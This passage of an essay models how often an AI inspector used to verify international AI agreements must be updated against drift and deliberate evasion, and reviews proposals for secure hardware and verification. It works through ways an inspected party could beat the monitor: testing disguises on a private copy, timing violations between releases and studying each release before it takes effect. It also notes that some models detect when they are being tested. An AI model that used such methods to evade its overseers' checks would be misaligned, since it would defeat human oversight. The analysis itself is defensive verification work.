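| 95% | 0.074*h* | 27 days | 54 days |
| 99% | 0.0145*h* | 5 days | 11 days |

This optimistically assumes that each update is current on the day of its release. If collecting examples, labelling them, testing and delivery take *r* days, the newest training examples are already *r* days old when the update arrives, so the longest safe interval is *h* × log₂(1/*f*) − *r*. With a half-life of one year, a target of 90% and a delay of 30 days, the operators have to update every 25 days instead of every 55. If the delay is longer than 55 days, no update schedule meets the target.

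Kan and colleagues' yearly F1 scores for Drebin, the Android classifier, provide a rough check on the formula. With a starting score of 0.72 in 2015 and a two-year half-life, the formula predicts 0.51, 0.36 and 0.25 for the next three years. The actual scores were 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39. The formula fits well at first, but then the decline levelled off, perhaps because some malware families hardly changed. Haque and colleagues found a similar early half-life, but their data came from the same archive.

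The formula was less reliable for timing updates within a single year. Following it would have meant updating after less than four months, when Drebin's score had barely changed. An operator who updates on the average schedule will make some unnecessary updates and still be unprepared for sudden drops.

### Evasion after each release

The other model covers deliberate evasion. Suppose evaders need *a* days to get past each new release, and a release comes out every *T* days. If each release makes evaders start again, the detector works *a*/*T* of the time, or always if *a* is larger than *T*. For example, if evaders need two days and releases are weekly, the detector works 29% of the time.

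Response time matters here only if an update has to counter a particular evasion. Operators could change the features the detector relies on once a week, even if they hadn't noticed anyone evading it. But suppose they must first find each evasion and build a repair, which they release as soon as it is ready. If attackers take *a* days to adapt and operators take *r* days to respond, the detector works for *a* days out of every *a* + *r*. With two days to adapt and four to respond, it works 33% of the time.

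Fixed release dates can reduce the benefit of a fast response. If releases are weekly, the detector fails on day 2, and the response takes ten days, the repair is ready on day 12 and goes out on day 14. The detector then works for 2 days in 14, or 14% of the time. Cutting the response time to six days would gain nothing, because the repair would be ready on day 8 and would still wait until day 14. Cutting it to five days would let the repair go out on day 7 and double the share of time the detector works.

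The model's weakest assumption is that evaders start from scratch each time, because *a* shrinks if they can reuse most of an old disguise. It also assumes the detector works perfectly until the evaders succeed and not at all afterwards, whereas real detectors usually fail on some disguises before others.

### Why working time is not the chance of being caught

A filter that works two days in every seven, or 29% of the time, stops about 29% of the spam if spammers send it evenly. An inspected party would choose when to break the rules. It could wait the two days it needs to beat each new release of the inspector, then break the rules during the other five. The inspector might then miss every violation that takes less than five days.

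Long violations are harder to fit between releases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, is about activities that use thousands of AI chips for multiple months. A 90-day training run would span 12 or 13 weekly releases. The party could pause the run for the first two days after each release, losing 29% of its time, but it would also have to hide the code and the partly trained model during every pause.

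Research experiments can be much smaller. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100 AI chips. Many such experiments might fit between releases. The party would be easier to detect when testing whether an idea works at large scale, because that takes far more computing power.

Old records would help the inspector more than anything else in these models. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of an organisation's code, kept for later audit, and War on the Rocks describes a regime in which laboratories and cloud providers must generate tamper-evident records. If the operators run each new version of the inspector on both old and new records, a disguise has to evade every later version as well as the current one.

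If each monthly version has a 10% chance of recognising a disguise that its predecessors missed, the chance that at least one recognises it within three years is 1 − 0.9³⁶, or about 98%. This is optimistic, since successive versions of a model probably share many blind spots. A late discovery may also be of limited use if the party already has the forbidden model. But unlike spammers, a party that expects later versions to reread its files has to worry about detection methods that nobody has invented yet.

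### Slow, medium and fast adaptation

Applying the two models to an AI inspector takes several guesses, because nobody has measured any of the inputs. The table assumes the following:

- In the slow case the half-life is two years, as for the frozen Android classifiers. The party needs 90 days to get past a release because it has no copy of the inspector and risks exposure with each test.
- In the medium case the half-life is one year and the party needs 14 days.
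- In the fast case the half-life is three months and the party needs two days. It has its own copy and can test in private, roughly like Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers.
- The response time is 30 days in all three cases. The operators want to keep 90% of the starting detection rate despite drift, and to have an inspector that nobody has beaten for 90% of the time.

| Case | Longest interval for drift | Longest interval for evasion | Working time with monthly releases | Working time if each repair has to answer a known evasion |
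|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 81 days | 100 days | 100% | 75% |
| Medium | 25 days | 15 days | 47% | 32% |
| Fast | No interval is short enough | 2 days | 7% | 6% |

The last three columns assume that each release makes the evader start again. With these numbers, the operators would have to update the inspector a little more than four times a year in the slow case, about every two weeks in the medium case, and every two days in the fast case.

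I don't think the fast case is workable. Two days leaves little time to test a release, and the faulty updates from McAfee and CrowdStrike came from skipping tests. The operators would do better to stop the party from testing in private than to release faster. Preventing private testing might turn the two days into weeks.

Trust in the inspector may depend on giving the inspected party a copy. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov and colleagues point out that full verification with today's secure hardware in effect requires models whose weights are public. They also warn that open models would let adversaries construct misleading inputs offline. The easiest inspector to verify is therefore the most likely to need frequent updates.

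Leading AI companies now release new frontier models every few months, which gives some idea of the half-life. When a party starts writing code with a new model, its code, logs and experiments may all look different, even if it is following every rule. The new model may also be better at finding ways past the inspector. If parties switch models every three months, an inspector updated once a year would spend most of its time reading work produced with tools newer than its last update. That suggests updating the inspector at least quarterly, regardless of what evaders do.

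Still, model releases are only a rough guide to how often the inspector would need updating. A new model might write code so similar to the last one's that the inspector works just as well. The forbidden activity may also change much less than the tools. For example, a large training run needs many chips whichever model wrote the code.

### What published proposals say about updating

Some proposals for trusted AI inspectors depend on the inspector staying the same. In the proposal by Shumailov and colleagues, the parties agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on inputs and outputs. In their audit example, a regulator and a business hard-code these into the system, which may answer only "YES" or "NO" to whether the business stores private data dangerously. The model must also be unable to learn or remember anything between uses. Shumailov and colleagues would vet the model at the start and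 monitor it while it runs, but they set out no procedure for replacing it.

A frozen model also keeps its weaknesses. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, to check proposed colourings of a thousand random graphs. A colouring is valid if no two connected points share a colour. The model's answers were right 35% of the time, and it identified only 14% of the valid colourings as valid. A newer model would presumably do much better, so parties that had agreed on a frozen inspector would soon want to replace it even if nobody had evaded it.

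*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, by Duddu and He, shows what replacement would involve. The secure hardware hashes the program it is running and signs the hash together with a fresh random number from the party doing the checking, so that nobody can replay an old signature. That party then compares the hash with the one it expects. Any change to the program changes the hash, so every party has to learn and accept a new value at each update.

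Duddu and He assume adversaries who know the defence and use its responses to improve their attacks, which is the right kind of test. But those adversaries try to make the model leak secrets, whereas an inspected party would try to make it overlook something. A defence that works against the first kind of attack may not work against the second.

The hardware underneath needs updates too. According to an Intel report cited by Baker and colleagues, people found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for this kind of secure computing, or about one a week. Manufacturers can repair some flaws with new firmware, the low-level software built into a device, but others are permanent. Baker and colleagues illustrate the cost of replacing chips with four million H100s, which at $30,000 each would come to $120 billion.

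The most detailed plan for updates comes from Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose attaching a sealed processor to each AI chip to check that the chip follows agreed rules. The plan isn't for an AI inspector, but the political problem is the same:

1. A small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign each update.
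2. Each update expires after a set time, for example three months. The first versions might last only one month so that the makers can fix bugs quickly.
3. If no new update arrives in time, the device locks down.
4. If the approvers cannot agree on a new update, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current one.

Aarne and Petrie expect that lifetimes could grow as the software matures, but might have to shrink again if AI develops so fast that the rules need frequent changes. Their lifetimes of one and three months are close to the drift intervals in the medium and slow cases above, but they chose them to keep everyone on the same rules and to fix faults, not from an estimate of how fast somebody would evade the rules.

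Putting more of the checking into hardware would make updates far slower. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that chips with a built-in checking processor would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, from when the manufacturer starts work. If a new frontier model came out every three months, 15 to 32 models would be released in that time. For this reason, they want the processor's rules to be updatable, so that only the fixed parts would have to last that long.

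### When a single miss matters

A spam filter can miss 1% of spam and still be good, but an inspector that misses one forbidden training run may have failed at its only important task, so a target of 90% looks too low. With a half-life of one year, however, keeping 99% of the starting rate would take an update every five days, about ten times as many as keeping 90%. Updating more often would not make an inspector better than it was on the day of its release.

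Adding different checks is probably cheaper. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. If each layer missed half of all violations and the misses were independent, 1 in 64 violations would get past all six.

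The layers wouldn't be fully independent, and most of the technical ones don't exist yet in a form that could withstand a determined state. Whistleblowers and interviews are available now, and they work because large AI projects involve many people (OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors), but Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people needed. Visits to data centres are also possible now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

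Baker and colleagues also suggest that evading one layer may expose a party to detection by another. A state that wanted to get around a check built into a chip might need engineers to find a flaw in the design, and any of them could report the attempt. Spammers faced little of this risk, because spam filtering did not include interviewing the people who wrote the spam.

### Known parties and real penalties

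The states or companies that sign an agreement are fewer than spammers and easier to identify and punish, so an AI inspector may remain useful after a much larger drop in accuracy than a spam filter would.

Suppose a party would lose ten times as much by getting caught as it would gain from a successful violation. Breaking the rules then benefits the party, on average, only if the chance of being caught is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. An inspector that starts out catching 90% of violations would still catch 11% after its detection rate had halved three times. If the rate halves every year, the inspector would deter this party for more than three years without an update.

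The deterrence argument depends on the party not knowing how well its own disguise works. If the party has tested the disguise on its own copy of the inspector, it has almost no chance of being caught by that inspector, whatever the average detection rate. The operators therefore have another reason to keep copies out of the party's hands and to recheck old records with new versions.

Penalties also have to be credible. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal, but Scher notes that no state has ever used this right. War on the Rocks proposes that the parties agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows. A party that refuses to cooperate can be treated as a violator, as Baker and colleagues say already happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

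Known parties can also do the forbidden work elsewhere. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists concealed code and development at an unregistered organisation among the ways to evade inspections of AI developers. Updating the inspector would not help against development at an unregistered organisation. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding covert projects.

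### Too few violations to learn from

Spam filters had huge amounts of labelled spam to learn from, but an AI inspector might see no confirmed violation for years. That could mean either that everyone is complying or that the inspector is missing every violation.

The operators would have plenty of examples of permitted work, so they could at least retrain the inspector as ordinary code and records change, and measure its false positives. They would have to make their own examples of violations. A team could write forbidden training code, disguise it in as many ways as it can think of, and plant it among ordinary files. If the inspector finds all of 150 randomly chosen examples, the operators can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 2% of violations *of that kind*. Like Li and colleagues' retraining procedure, such a test doesn't cover disguises the defenders haven't thought of.

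Other sources can also show that the inspector has missed a violation. Scher suggests that outsiders test the abilities of a party's AI models. If the agreement forbids research that would improve the models and they improve, somebody may have broken the rules. The tests can't prove a violation, because researchers are poor at predicting what a given amount of research will produce, and some models can now detect when they are being tested. But an unexplained improvement would be a good reason to reread that party's records and look for something new. A confirmed report from a whistleblower would be more useful, because it would give the operators a real example of what the inspector had missed.

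A response time of 30 days looks optimistic, because it is measured from the first successful evasion. Without users to complain about what got through, the operators might take months to notice. In the medium case, if they repaired the inspector only in response to known evasions, a six-month response time would leave it working only 7% of the time. The operators should therefore change the inspector regularly, without waiting for evidence that somebody has beaten it.

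### Updates that the inspected party must approve

Antivirus companies could release updates without malware authors' permission. A party inspected by an AI, however, would probably insist on reviewing each new version of the inspector, since a bad one might leak that party's secrets or accuse it falsely.

The review adds to the response time, but the larger problem is that it lets the party see each release before it takes effect. If the party can study a release for *v* days beforehand, the inspector works for only *a* − *v* days after each release. In the medium case with monthly releases, a ten-day review cuts the share of time the inspector works from 47% to 13%. In the fast case, with a review of two days or more, the party has already beaten each release by the time it takes effect.

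A veto over updates is worse. Aarne and Petrie worry that an approver could find a way around the checks on its own chips and then refuse to sign updates for anyone else's. They propose letting a majority extend the current version, which would keep everyone's chips running. For an inspector, though, an extension would suit the party that has already beaten the current version.

An agreement could reduce the problem in a few ways:

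- The parties could approve a method for producing updates, with limits on what the inspector may read and report, and let a neutral body apply it. They would review the limits once and not each new set of weights.
- They could leave some things outside the approval process, such as which files the inspector examines closely each week.
- They could agree that if a party blocks an update for more than, say, 30 days, human inspectors get wider access until it stops. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that more access, such as physical inspections, can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready.

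The first of these needs a neutral body that everyone trusts, which has little precedent between two rivals. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms-control agreements. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. Multilateral agreements used an outside or purpose-built body in about half of cases. Two states might therefore prefer to supply each other's inspectors. The inspecting side would then be able to update its inspector faster, but the inspected side would have more reason to demand a long review.

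The last option seems the most promising to me, because it puts the party causing a delay at a disadvantage. The agreement also doesn't depend on the inspector always being up to date. Human inspectors are slow and expensive, but a party can't run thousands of private tests on them.
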